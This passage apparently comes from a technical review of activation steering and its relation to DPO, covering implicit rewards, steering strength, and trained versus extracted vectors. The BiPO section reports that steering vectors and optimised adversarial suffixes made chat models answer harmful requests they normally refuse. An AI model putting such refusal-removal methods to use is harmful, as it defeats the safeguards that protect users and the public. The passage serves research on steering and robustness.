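The finite-difference form did best on all three models, which suggests that tailoring the shift to each prompt helps. Its advantage was much smaller in free text. A language model rated how strongly answers showed the intended behaviour on a scale of 0 to 10, and the average rose from 2.9 to 3.5 for the chat version of Llama 2 and from 4.46 to 4.55 for the base version.

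These results do not show that the method predicts the effect of a real gradient step. With $\eta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and 50 examples, the formula multiplies a tiny difference by 20,000, which extends the tangent at the starting point far beyond the range where it closely approximates a real step. The main experiments compare accuracies and do not compare the estimated shift with the shift after an actual update.

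Rounding could also be a problem. In one test on Llama 2 7B, only about 5 million of the 3.1 billion weight changes exceeded $10^{-10}$, and in 32-bit arithmetic, adding a smaller change to a weight of 0.01 leaves the weight the same. But discarding the smaller changes lowered accuracy from 0.72 to 0.64, so at least some of them took effect.

The cruder approximation, the unit kernel, worked better on a different task. Sharma and Trivedi steered the Llama 2 chat model towards the distribution of survey answers given by different demographic groups, using a cross-entropy loss over the answer options. The unit kernel lowered the KL divergence from the groups' answers from 2.1–2.5 to 0.7–1.0, while the finite-difference form barely lowered it for most groups. Sharma and Trivedi do not establish why the results differed.

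They also claim that the difference of means is a special case of the unit-kernel form, with the loss $-\lVert h^+ - h^- \rVert^2$. The gradient with respect to the wanted state $h^+$ does give a step along $h^+ - h^-$ if the unwanted state $h^-$ is held fixed. But a steering vector added to both states leaves their difference unchanged, so the gradient of this loss with respect to that vector is zero. The loss also has no minimum and contains no output probabilities. The special case therefore does not link the difference of means to DPO.

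Both forms of COLD-Steer are more accurately described as one-step training than as training-free. Sharma and Trivedi call the method training-free because it makes no lasting change to the weights and needs no repeated optimisation, but it does require a backward pass for every example. The unit-kernel vector is exactly the result of one step of gradient descent from a vector of zeros, so it is a trained vector under the definition used here, though a very lightly trained one. The finite-difference form stores a gradient as large as the part of the model it adjusts, and uses a temporarily altered copy of the weights on every prompt. On pairs, it took on average 43% longer to run than the difference of means and about a third less time than the trained vector.

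### Activation differences as search directions

Huang and Galatolo's method for running DPO without backpropagation uses the link in the other direction, from activations to weights. If the differences between activations for preferred and rejected answers contain information about the DPO gradient, random weight changes restricted to the directions of those differences should lower the loss more reliably than unrestricted ones.

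The guided method produced a better model than unrestricted random search. In the same kind of judged comparison as before, it won on 40.8% of the 500 prompts and random search won on 27.2%, with ties on the rest. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, which is about 204 prompts to 136. A smaller judge gave a similar result, 36.0% to 25.8%. The guided method also used momentum, which may account for a little of the difference, although momentum had only a modest effect on the training loss.

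Huang and Galatolo did not test random subspaces of the same rank, so one might suspect that searching fewer dimensions was enough. A result from Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko makes this unlikely. For random steps of fixed length within a subspace of dimension $r$, the variance of the first-order improvement is proportional to

$$\frac{\lVert P_U\, g \rVert^2}{r}$$

where $P_U$ projects onto the subspace and $g$ is the gradient. A random subspace with half as many dimensions contains, on average, half as much of the gradient's squared length, so the ratio stays the same. Their experiments agree. In a small transformer, the best of many unrestricted random changes raised accuracy by 0.003, and the best within a random low-dimensional subspace raised it by 0.002. Within the span of the first ten or so retraining steps, the gain was 0.090.

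The guided directions therefore probably captured more of the DPO gradient than random directions would. But the same would be true of almost any directions taken from the layer's inputs, because the input side of the gradient is built from those inputs. The variant that used the activations of both answers without subtracting them also beat unrestricted search, by 37.2% to 28.6%. Its direct comparison with the subtracted version was too close to show which was better.

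The experiment supports using activations to find DPO updates, but gives only slight evidence that subtracting them helps. Like the overlap between the ProFS subspace and the DPO gradient, it is evidence about the subspace of the update, not its size or sign. It also does not support adding the differences to a layer's output, as steering does, because they entered on the input side of each weight matrix.

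## The reward that a steered model implicitly maximises

Steering corresponds to DPO in objective if the steered model maximises a reward that people care about, with a KL penalty. When the steering vector is added after the final normalisation, both the KL-regularised objective and the reward have exact formulas.

### Steering as exponential tilting

Adding $\alpha v$ to the final hidden state adds $\alpha\, v \cdot e_y$ to the logit of every token $y$. The softmax function then gives

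$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\alpha\, v \cdot e_y)}{Z_\alpha(x)}, \qquad Z_\alpha(x) = \sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(j \mid x)\exp(\alpha\, v \cdot e_j)$$

Steering multiplies each token's probability by $\exp(\alpha\, v\cdot e_y)$, and the division by $Z_\alpha$ makes the results sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The formula is the same as the solution of the KL-regularised problem behind DPO, with one token in place of a whole answer. At each position, the steered next-token distribution is therefore the one that maximises

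$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[v \cdot e_y\right] - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward for a token $y$ is $v \cdot e_y$, and the steering strength $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, so a strength of 10 corresponds to $\beta = 0.1$. Only the product $\alpha v$ affects the model, so the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Doubling the vector and halving the strength doubles both the reward and the penalty, which leaves the model unchanged.

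The formula explains why the vector $(0.5, 1)$ in the earlier three-token example gave most of the probability to C, an unintended token. The vector's rewards are 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 1 for C, so the model moves towards C, which has the highest reward.

A theorem in Dymetman's note shows that, of all next-token distributions with a given average output embedding, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. By this measure, steering at this point makes the smallest change that shifts the average embedding by a given amount. That doesn't make the change desirable, because people have no preferences about average embeddings.

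Every steered model maximises its own implicit reward, but the formula restricts that reward in two ways. The reward must be linear in the output embeddings. In GPT-2 medium, each embedding has 1,024 components and there are about 50,000 tokens, so a steering vector cannot produce most assignments of rewards to tokens. The reward must also be the same in every context, so a vector that rewards "Yes" does so after every question, even when "Yes" is the wrong answer.

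The earlier multiple-choice example suggests that a vector added at a middle layer avoids both restrictions, but its implicit reward no longer has a simple formula.

### The reward behind a difference of means

Suppose that $v$ is a difference of means recorded after the final normalisation. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a term that depends only on the context, so

$$v \cdot e_y = \underset{c\,\in\,\text{wanted}}{\text{mean}} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c) \; - \underset{c\,\in\,\text{unwanted}}{\text{mean}} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c) \; + \text{constant}$$

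where $c$ runs over the example texts. A token earns a high reward if the model considers it much more likely after the wanted examples than after the unwanted ones. If the wanted examples are polite letters and "Sincerely" is a hundred times as probable after them, that word earns an extra reward of $\log 100$, about 4.6. A preference label compares two answers in the same context, whereas this reward compares the same token in two sets of contexts. The two may agree, since polite words often follow polite text, but nothing in the construction makes them agree.

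*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* calls this difference the token's log-odds and uses it to predict what happens as the strength grows. The main result follows from one derivative:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log \pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = v \cdot e_y - \mathbb{E}_{j \sim \pi_\alpha}\left[v \cdot e_j\right]$$

As $\alpha$ increases, a token gains probability for as long as its reward is above the steered model's average reward. That average also rises with $\alpha$, because its derivative is the variance of the reward, and it eventually exceeds the reward of every token except those with the highest reward. Most tokens therefore rise in probability to a peak and then decline, and tokens with higher rewards peak at larger $\alpha$. In the limit, all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest reward, as in the KL-regularised problem when $\beta$ approaches zero.

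To prove that off-target tokens peak before target tokens, the paper makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept, that every context contains tokens from only one concept, that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly, and that a token is more likely after a context from its own concept. Under these assumptions, target tokens have positive log-odds and off-target tokens have log-odds of zero or less, so the off-target tokens peak first. The steering strength at which a token peaks varies with context, so no single strength suits every prompt. The paper reports that experiments on eleven language models support its predictions.

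### Token-level tilting and the sequence-level optimum

DPO assigns a reward to the whole answer, whereas tilting handles each token separately. The difference matters when an early token affects later ones, as this reference's own example below shows.

A model writes two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. The first is equally likely to be either, and the second repeats the first with probability 0.9. Each *a* has a reward of 1, and $\beta = 1$. A vector that raises the logit of *a* by 1 relative to that of *b* gives token-level tilting. The sequence-level optimum instead multiplies the probability of each whole answer by $e$ raised to its total reward, then renormalises.

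| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Token-level tilting | Sequence-level optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 2 | 0.450 | 0.702 | 0.822 |
| *ab* | 1 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| *ba* | 1 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| *bb* | 0 | 0.450 | 0.207 | 0.111 |
| First token is *a* | | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Token-level tilting undervalues a first *a*. It counts the reward that this token earns at once, but not the reward that its likely successor will earn. The sequence-level optimum chooses the next token according to

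$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\left(\frac{r_t}{\beta}\right) G(y_{\leq t})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the token itself. The factor $G$ is the average of $\exp(\text{future reward}/\beta)$ when the reference model completes the answer. In the example, $G$ is $0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55$ after *a* and $0.1e + 0.9 = 1.17$ after *b*. The odds of *a* at the first position are therefore $e \times 2.55/1.17 = 5.9$ instead of $e$, which gives the probability of 0.86.

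With $\beta = 1$, the steered model's implicit reward for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios over positions:

$$\log\frac{\pi_v(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \left(v \cdot e_{y_t} - \log Z_t\right)$$

The normaliser $Z_t$ depends on the earlier tokens, so the steered model's implicit reward isn't the sum of the token rewards. In the example, $\log Z_2$ is 0.93 after *a* and 0.16 after *b*. A first *a* therefore adds only $1 - 0.78 = 0.22$ to the implicit reward, while a second *a* adds 1. Both *ab* and *ba* contain one *a*, but the implicit reward is 0.78 higher for *ba*.

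Token-level tilting falls moderately short of the optimum here. On the sequence-level objective (expected reward minus KL divergence), the reference model scores 1.00, token-level tilting 1.35 and the optimum 1.40. Increasing the strength of the vector to about 1.6 raises the score to 1.39 and the probability of a first *a* to 0.83. But the stronger vector overshoots at the second position, where it produces *a* after a first *b* with probability 0.35, compared with 0.23 at the optimum. The best strength for a fixed vector is no longer exactly $1/\beta$, because it must also compensate for the missing factor $G$.

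A separate vector for each position can reach the optimum in this case by raising the logit of *a* by 1.78 at the first position and by 1 at the second. In longer answers, $G$ generally depends on everything written so far, so even one vector per position isn't enough. DPO can avoid this problem in principle, because its loss compares the probabilities of whole answers, and a flexible enough policy can learn how each token affects the rest.

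The problem is most serious when the whole reward comes at the end, as in a mathematics problem marked right or wrong, so every token before the last has zero reward. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and the reference model would finish correctly with probability $p$ after a given token, that token's factor is $G = 1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.4 for a token that leads to success 80% of the time and 1.3 for one that leads to success 20% of the time. Cai and colleagues likewise derive next-token shifts that depend on how likely each continuation is to succeed.

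Fixed vectors near the output may have imitated the reinforcement-learned models poorly partly because such a vector gives each token nearly the same bonus everywhere, although a token's value depends on the point the solution has reached. When Cai and colleagues let the vector's strength vary from token to token, the learned strengths were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1 at lower and middle layers, but clustered near 0 and 1 at late layers. So near the output, the model did best when the vector was switched on for some tokens and off for others.

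Cai and colleagues compared different tokens' contributions to the vector's gradient and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.14 near the output and 0.019 at lower and middle layers. These contributions were more closely aligned near the output, where a fixed vector did worst, so the vector's direction was apparently not the problem.

If a token is usually a good one to write, a trained vector can include part of that token's future value in its fixed reward. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined last-layer vectors trained by reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Over 1,000 prompts, it identified the token whose probability at the start of the answer the vector changed most. Adding this token to each prompt, without steering, reproduced a substantial fraction of the vector's gain in accuracy. Much of the benefit apparently came from starting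 the answer in a way that led to better reasoning. A difference of means reflects such consequences only where the example texts happen to reflect them.

### Choosing vectors for the sequence-level objective

One can also start from the objective and look for the steering vectors that come closest to solving it. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use a separate vector $u_t$ for each position of the answer and optimise all of them afresh for every prompt:

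$$\max_{u}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_u}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_u \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R$ is a reward for the whole answer, $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$, and $\pi_u$ is the model with the vectors added after the final normalisation. This is the problem from which DPO is derived, restricted to policies that steering can produce. Its solution is the steered policy with the smallest KL divergence to the unrestricted optimum $\pi^*$, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u \| \pi^*)$. Entesari and colleagues point out that steering generally cannot produce $\pi^*$ itself.

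The KL divergence is awkward to optimise directly, because a change to one token also changes which contexts the model meets later. They replace it with a quadratic penalty:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t u_t^\top \bar F_t\, u_t, \qquad F_t = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(e_y - \bar e_t)(e_y - \bar e_t)^\top$$

The Fisher information matrix $F_t$ is the covariance of the output embeddings under the model's next-token probabilities, and $\bar F_t$ is its average over answers from the reference model. When steering is viewed as tilting, the penalty at each position is half the variance of the token reward $u_t \cdot e_y$. This penalty is zero for a vector that raises every logit by the same amount, since such a vector does not change the probabilities, whereas a penalty on the vector's length would be positive.

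Entesari and colleagues prove that, for answers of a fixed length, the gradient of this penalty matches that of the full KL divergence to first order in the size of the vectors. The effect of each token on later contexts enters only at second order. The guarantee applies only to small vectors. At the first token of the two-token example, raising the logit of *a* by 1 gives a penalty of 0.125, close to the true KL divergence of 0.111, but raising it by 4 gives a penalty of 2.0 when the true divergence is only 0.60.

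*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) sets up a similar analysis for a vector added at an inner layer, using the derivatives of the logits with respect to that layer's hidden state. If $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives, a small vector $\gamma v$ changes the logits by about $\gamma J v$, and the KL divergence at that position is about half the variance of these changes. An inner-layer vector of the same length can therefore change the output much more in some contexts than in others.

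The algorithm of Entesari and colleagues, called MISVO, works as follows:

1. Start with every $u_t$ at zero, sample $K$ answers from the steered model, and score each one with $R$.
2. For each position, multiply $e_{y_t} - \bar e_t$ by the amount by which the answer's score exceeds the average score of the other answers, and average the results over the $K$ answers.
3. Subtract $\lambda \bar F_t u_t$, and move $u_t$ a small step in the resulting direction.
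4. Repeat for $N$ rounds, and return the best-scoring answer from any round.

The first step is closely related to DPO, although Entesari and colleagues do not make this comparison. With two sampled answers, of which $y^+$ has the higher score, the update to $u_t$ starts in the direction

$$\frac{R^+ - R^-}{2}\left[\left(e_{y_t^+} - \bar e_t^{\,+}\right) - \left(e_{y_t^-} - \bar e_t^{\,-}\right)\right]$$

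The bracketed term is the contribution of position $t$ to the DPO descent direction for an added vector. Unlike DPO, this method weights each pair by the gap in reward, keeps the positions separate instead of summing them, and uses answers to one prompt instead of a whole dataset.

The experiments covered two tasks. In one, a reward model scored answers to 500 prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In the other, the reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, on 120 problems from MBPP+, a set of programming exercises. The comparisons were with best-of-$N$, which samples answers from the unsteered model and keeps the best, and with AISP, an earlier method that searches for vectors at the same point in the model. All methods drew the same number of answers for each prompt, 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the larger ones. Each cell gives best-of-$N$,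 AISP (at its better setting for the programming task) and MISVO:

| Model | Reward of the best answer | Unit tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 / 9.09 / 9.29 | 70.3 / 67.5 / 73.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 / 9.27 / 9.56 | 73.9 / 74.2 / 76.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 / 11.07 / 10.80 | 73.3 / 70.8 / 73.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 / 10.00 / 10.25 | not tested |

Entesari and colleagues report the highest mean reward in six of the seven comparisons, although one of the six is a tie with best-of-$N$ on Llama's programming problems. The gains on the other two programming tests are two to four points, with standard deviations of up to 2.7 over three runs, so they are fairly uncertain. On the preference task, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so the gains might have been smaller with a different judge.

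The penalty limited how far the model moved. On 100 prompts with the smallest model, the KL divergence, summed over positions, was 47.5 for MISVO, 162 for steering with no penalty and 304 for AISP. MISVO also found the best answers of the three. Penalising the plain length of the vectors kept the divergence below 1, but the best answers scored 8.39, less than the 8.89 from best-of-256.

Even so, the final policies were probably nowhere near the optimum of the stated objective. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, so a divergence of 47.5 subtracts 47.5 from the reward, while the best answers scored only about 10. The unsteered model incurs no penalty and would almost certainly score higher on the objective than the steered one. This comparison is approximate, because Entesari and colleagues measured the divergence on answers from the unsteered model instead of the steered one. The results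 show that steering helps to search for high-scoring answers, but not that a steered model can come close to the policy that DPO is designed to find.

### Steering as a change in prior belief

The tilting formula covers only vectors added at the very end of the model, and most steering takes place earlier. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a similar law for middle layers, with concepts in place of tokens. They suggest that a model acts as if it held a degree of belief in a concept $c$, such as a certain personality, and that steering changes its prior odds while examples in the prompt add evidence:

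$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\kappa}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $b$ is the log prior odds, and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant $a$ measures the effect of the vector, $\gamma$ measures the effect of the examples, and $\kappa$ makes their evidence grow sublinearly with $N$. The first term follows if the model represents the concept along one direction and a logistic classifier can detect it.

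The law predicts that behaviour changes along an S-shaped curve as either $m$ or $N^{1-\kappa}$ grows, and that increasing one can substitute for increasing the other. If $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the concept becomes more likely than not after 16 examples without steering. With $m = 1$, this happens after four examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this with difference-of-means vectors on five undesirable or unusual personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. Each dataset contained 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a certain thing. "Yes" matched the persona for half the questions and "No" for the other half. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona.

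On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the law predicted the average probability of a matching answer at strengths left out of the fit (correlation 0.98) and the number of examples needed to reach even odds (correlation 0.97). The pattern held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond those ranges, the effect was no longer proportional to the size of the vector. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and on Phi-4-mini it had no clear effect.

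An S-shaped curve on its own is weak evidence for beliefs and priors. When nearly all the probability goes to two answers, the probability of either is a logistic function of the margin between them, and almost any smooth margin is roughly linear over a short range. Two other findings are more informative. The effects of steering and examples add over a wide range of both, and one vector raised "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others, with the direction depending on the layers above the vector.

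If the law is right, it gives steering a much better implicit reward than tilting individual tokens does. Multiplying the odds of a concept $c$ by $e^{am}$ solves a KL-regularised problem over concepts, in which $c$ has reward $a$, its alternative has reward zero, and $\beta = 1/m$. If the model settled on a concept before it began to write and then kept to it, steering would reach the sequence-level optimum for that reward. In the two-token example, steering would then raise the odds of an answer made up mostly of *a*s, instead of favouring *a* separately at each position. Preference labels that always favoured the persona would express the same reward, so this is the most favourable case for a correspondence between the objectives of steering and DPO.

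This extension goes beyond what Bigelow and colleagues claim, and their experiments cannot confirm it. The experiments use one-word answers, so the token-level and sequence-level optima are the same. The researchers also fitted the law to averages over many questions, whereas DPO's loss depends on the margins of individual pairs. A vector could raise the average log-odds steadily while having quite different effects on individual questions.

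Song, Han and colleagues (2025) give a second, more abstract Bayesian account in *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions*. They treat a steering vector as evidence about a user's hidden preference, and the steered model as conditioning on that evidence. They assume that, with enough of the user's past text, the vector identifies the true preference almost with certainty. They compare it with a second vector that points to a wrong preference, and assume that the two preferences lead to clearly different outputs. If the first vector is accurate enough and the second strongly indicates the wrong preference, the first gives an output distribution closer, in KL divergence, to the ideal one for that user. The first vector also gives the same most likely output as the ideal distribution whenever that output leads all others by a large enough margin.

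These results assume that the model conditions on the vector, whereas in practice steering adds the vector to a hidden state. The theory does not model this addition or its strength, so it cannot predict when a vector is too weak or too strong. It describes what a good steering vector would achieve but does not show that adding a vector achieves it.

### The limits of increasing the strength

For a vector added after the final normalisation, the preference margin between two tokens grows in proportion to the vector's strength, without limit. This relationship does not hold for large vectors added at middle layers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Steering Works* on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using pairs of answers in which one expresses a target concept and the other does not. The tasks were questions about psychopathy, open-ended prompts about power-seeking, and ten concepts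 from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

They tracked two quantities, which they call preference and utility, as they varied the steering strength. Preference is the preference margin in favour of the answer that expresses the concept. Utility is the log-odds that the model writes either of the two answers instead of something else.

Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Difference-of-means vectors, trained vectors, low-rank adapters and direct changes to one weight matrix all gave curves of these general shapes when the researchers scaled them. Weight changes and activation shifts therefore respond similarly to scaling, but this is weak evidence about whether they have the same direction or reward.

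Xu and colleagues explain the curves by supposing that a model can process only hidden states close to those it met in training. They multiply the linear effect by a decay factor $D(m)$, which shrinks as the steered state leaves this region:

$$\text{preference} = (\alpha_p m + \beta_p)\,D(m) + b_p, \qquad D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

The constants $\alpha_p$, $\beta_p$ and $b_p$ set the slope and level of the line. The numbers $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ give the location, scale and speed of the decay, with separate values for positive and negative strengths. The formula for utility includes the decay factor but not the linear gain.

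With difference-of-means vectors, the preference formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variance in the curves for every task and model. The fits were usually almost as good on held-out questions, though the formula explained only 70% of the variance for one set of low-rank adapters on the psychopathy questions. A close fit is fairly easy to achieve, because the formula has nine adjustable parameters and the curves are smooth.

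There is also a simpler explanation for the shape of the preference curve, which the following calculation, this reference's own, makes plain. Ignore all the layers between the steering vector and the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard length, and let $w$ be the difference between two output embeddings. The margin is then proportional to

$$\frac{w \cdot (h + m v)}{\lVert h + m v \rVert} = \frac{w\cdot h + m\, w \cdot v}{\lVert h_\perp \rVert}\left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-1/2}$$

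where $h_\perp$ is the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$, $m_0 = -h \cdot v/\lVert v\rVert^2$ and $L = \lVert h_\perp\rVert^2/\lVert v\rVert^2$. This is exactly the formula that Xu and colleagues fitted, with $p = 1/2$ and $b_p = 0$. For example, if $h = (0, 1)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1,0)$, the margin is 0.20 at a strength of 0.2, 0.71 at a strength of 1 and 0.98 at a strength of 5. It can never exceed 1, however strong the vector becomes.

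Rescaling alone can therefore produce both the linear range and the plateau, even if there is no region of familiar hidden states. The layers in between surely matter, since each of them also rescales its input and may respond badly to unusual states. Fitted values of $p$ close to one half would favour the simpler explanation, rescaling alone, as would equal values of $L$ for positive and negative strengths.

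Xu and colleagues interpret the fall in utility as a loss of coherence and task competence, but they measure only the probability of two particular answers. A steered model that wrote a different but equally good restaurant review would also score lower. The measure detects probability moving away from both answers in the pair, as when the vector $(0.5, 1)$ lowered the combined probability of A and B from 0.67 to 0.45 in the three-token example.

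Steering strength therefore behaves like $1/\beta$ only within the linear range. Lowering $\beta$ in the KL-regularised problem always moves the optimal policy towards the highest-reward answers. Strengthening a middle-layer vector, however, eventually stops increasing the margin between the two answers, while both keep losing probability.

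## Vectors trained on a preference loss compared with extracted vectors

Gradient descent can fit a steering vector directly to preference pairs, using the same loss as DPO. Comparing this vector with a difference-of-means vector extracted from the same model shows whether the extracted vector is equally good.

### The BiPO objective

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). It applies DPO to a single vector $v$, added to the hidden states of one layer at every token position, while the model's weights stay frozen. The loss is

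$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi_{dv}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi_{dv}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{dv}$ is the model with $dv$ added, and the reference model is the same model with nothing added. The sign $d$ is redrawn for each batch and is 1 or −1 with equal probability. As in DPO, $\beta$ (here 0.1) determines how quickly a pair loses weight as its margin grows.

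When $d = 1$, this is the ordinary DPO loss with $v$ as the only trainable parameter. When $d = -1$, $v$ is subtracted, and the minus sign in front of the log ratios makes $y^-$ the preferred answer. A low loss therefore requires that adding $v$ favours $y^+$ and subtracting it favours $y^-$.

The random sign does not affect the first gradient, because $d$ appears there twice and $d^2 = 1$. It matters once the vector is large enough that the margin no longer changes linearly with it. Suppose that adding one vector raises the margin by 30 and subtracting it lowers the margin by only 10, while a second vector moves the margin by 20 either way. With $d = 1$ alone, the first vector has the lower loss, 0.05 against 0.13. Averaged over both signs, the first vector's loss is 0.18, while the second's is still 0.13. The random sign therefore favours vectors that lower the margin when subtracted by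 about as much as they raise it when added. For one-token answers and a vector added after the final normalisation, the margin is exactly linear, so the random sign has no effect.

A vector trained on the DPO loss need not be parallel to the DPO descent direction. Cao and colleagues started from a vector of zeros and used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each component of the gradient by its recent size. Its first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the components, so a gradient of $(4, 1)$ gives a step along $(1, 1)$, 31 degrees away. Training continued for up to 20 passes through the data. The result approximates the best single vector for the preference loss, but it may still perform much worse on that loss than trained weights could. Ferrao and colleagues, for example, found that fixed vectors could not lower their preference loss adequately.

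### RePS and the sparse variants

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that the reference model makes BiPO less effective when the wanted behaviour is unusual. Their examples come from AxBench, where the wanted reply includes an unrelated concept, such as gambling terms in a list of noble houses from a fantasy series. The unsteered model assigns such replies a very low probability.

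The shape of the loss supports their argument. Suppose the wanted answer starts with a log-probability 100 below that of the original answer. After training raises the margin by 50, BiPO gives the pair a weight of only $\sigma(-5)$, about 0.007, although the wanted answer's log-probability is still 50 below the original's.

Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), has a separate term for each direction. For positive steering with strength $\alpha$, it computes

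$$\Delta^+ = \frac{w^+}{|y^+|}\log \pi_{\alpha v}(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log \pi_{\alpha v}(y^- \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and

$$w^+ = \max\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x),\; 1\right)$$

The unsteered model still appears in the weight $w^+$, so "reference-free" means only that the loss no longer measures change from that model.

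This weight can make the positive half of RePS very similar to ordinary next-token training. For example, if the wanted and original answers each have 100 tokens, with average log-probabilities per token of −1.5 for the wanted answer and −0.5 for the original, then $w^+$ is 100 and $\Delta^+$ is −149.5. The logistic factor in the gradient is then almost one, and the wanted answer's average log-probability counts a hundred times as much as the original answer's.

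For the negative direction, RePS doesn't subtract the vector. It replaces the hidden state with

$$h - \frac{\max(v \cdot h,\, 0)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

which removes the component along $v$ only when that component is positive. If $v$ has length one, states with components of 3 and −1 end up with 0 and −1. Unlike the projection in ProFS, this edit depends on which end of the direction represents the concept. The second term, $\Delta^-$, then compares the answers with their roles exchanged. Its weight is usually 1, because the original answer is already the more probable one. The full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$, averaged over pairs, with a randomly chosen $\alpha$ at each training step.

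Two later methods are meant to produce sparser vectors. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) keeps BiPO's loss but adds the trained vector to the feature activations of a sparse autoencoder, then converts the result back into a hidden state. Bounhar and colleagues call the method reference-free, although its loss contains the same unsteered probabilities as BiPO's. *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) introduces CAS-BiPO, which keeps the vector in the hidden state's original coordinates and trains a mask that switches off most of its components. With 10% to 30% of the components, CAS-BiPO kept 97% to 100% of dense BiPO's effect on power-seeking, wealth-seeking and hallucination. The source of the sparsity is unclear, because the published penalty on the mask is multiplied by the same random sign as the vector and so averages to zero.

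### Extracted and trained vectors on the same model

If training a vector lowers the preference loss below that of the difference of means at the same layer, then the difference of means did not minimise that loss. Failure to lower the loss is weaker evidence that the difference of means was the best vector, since quite different vectors may have nearly the same loss. Most experiments also measure behaviour instead of the loss, and behaviour can improve or worsen for other reasons.

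Cao and colleagues compared BiPO with two kinds of extracted vector at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat. The first was Panickssery and colleagues' difference of means at the answer letter, and the second was a version computed from written answers. One test used 100 harmful requests. In a harder variant for defence, each request ended with a string optimised to make the model comply. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model answered:

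| Vector | Plain requests, vector added | Optimised strings, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 |
| Difference of means, answer letters | 0 | 16 |
| Difference of means, written answers | 0 | 3 |
| BiPO | 73 | 0 |

They attribute the failure of extraction to a mismatch between the prompt and the model's own behaviour. When they appended the letter of a harmful option and let the model continue with the extracted vector added, the model still refused in every training example. The hidden state at the letter apparently encoded which letter the model had read, but no tendency to act on it. This is consistent with the squared-distance objective, which doesn't include output probabilities.

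These particular extracted vectors did not do what BiPO's did, but the comparison doesn't show that extraction must fail at this task. On two other models, described below, subtracting a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts led the models to answer at least 80% of harmful requests.

Wu and colleagues tested vectors on 500 concepts for each combination of model and layer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a vector that ruins any one of them scores badly. These are the results for single vectors on Gemma 2:

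| Vector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Next-token loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

BiPO, the method closest to DPO, did worse than the difference of means in three of the four columns. RePS did much better than both, but so did the vector trained on the next-token loss, which was trained without rejected answers. Its improvement over the difference of means was 80% to 91% as large as that of RePS. On the larger Gemma 3 models, RePS beat it by only 0.01 and 0.04. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting the vector to the model's outputs rather than from the preference comparison.

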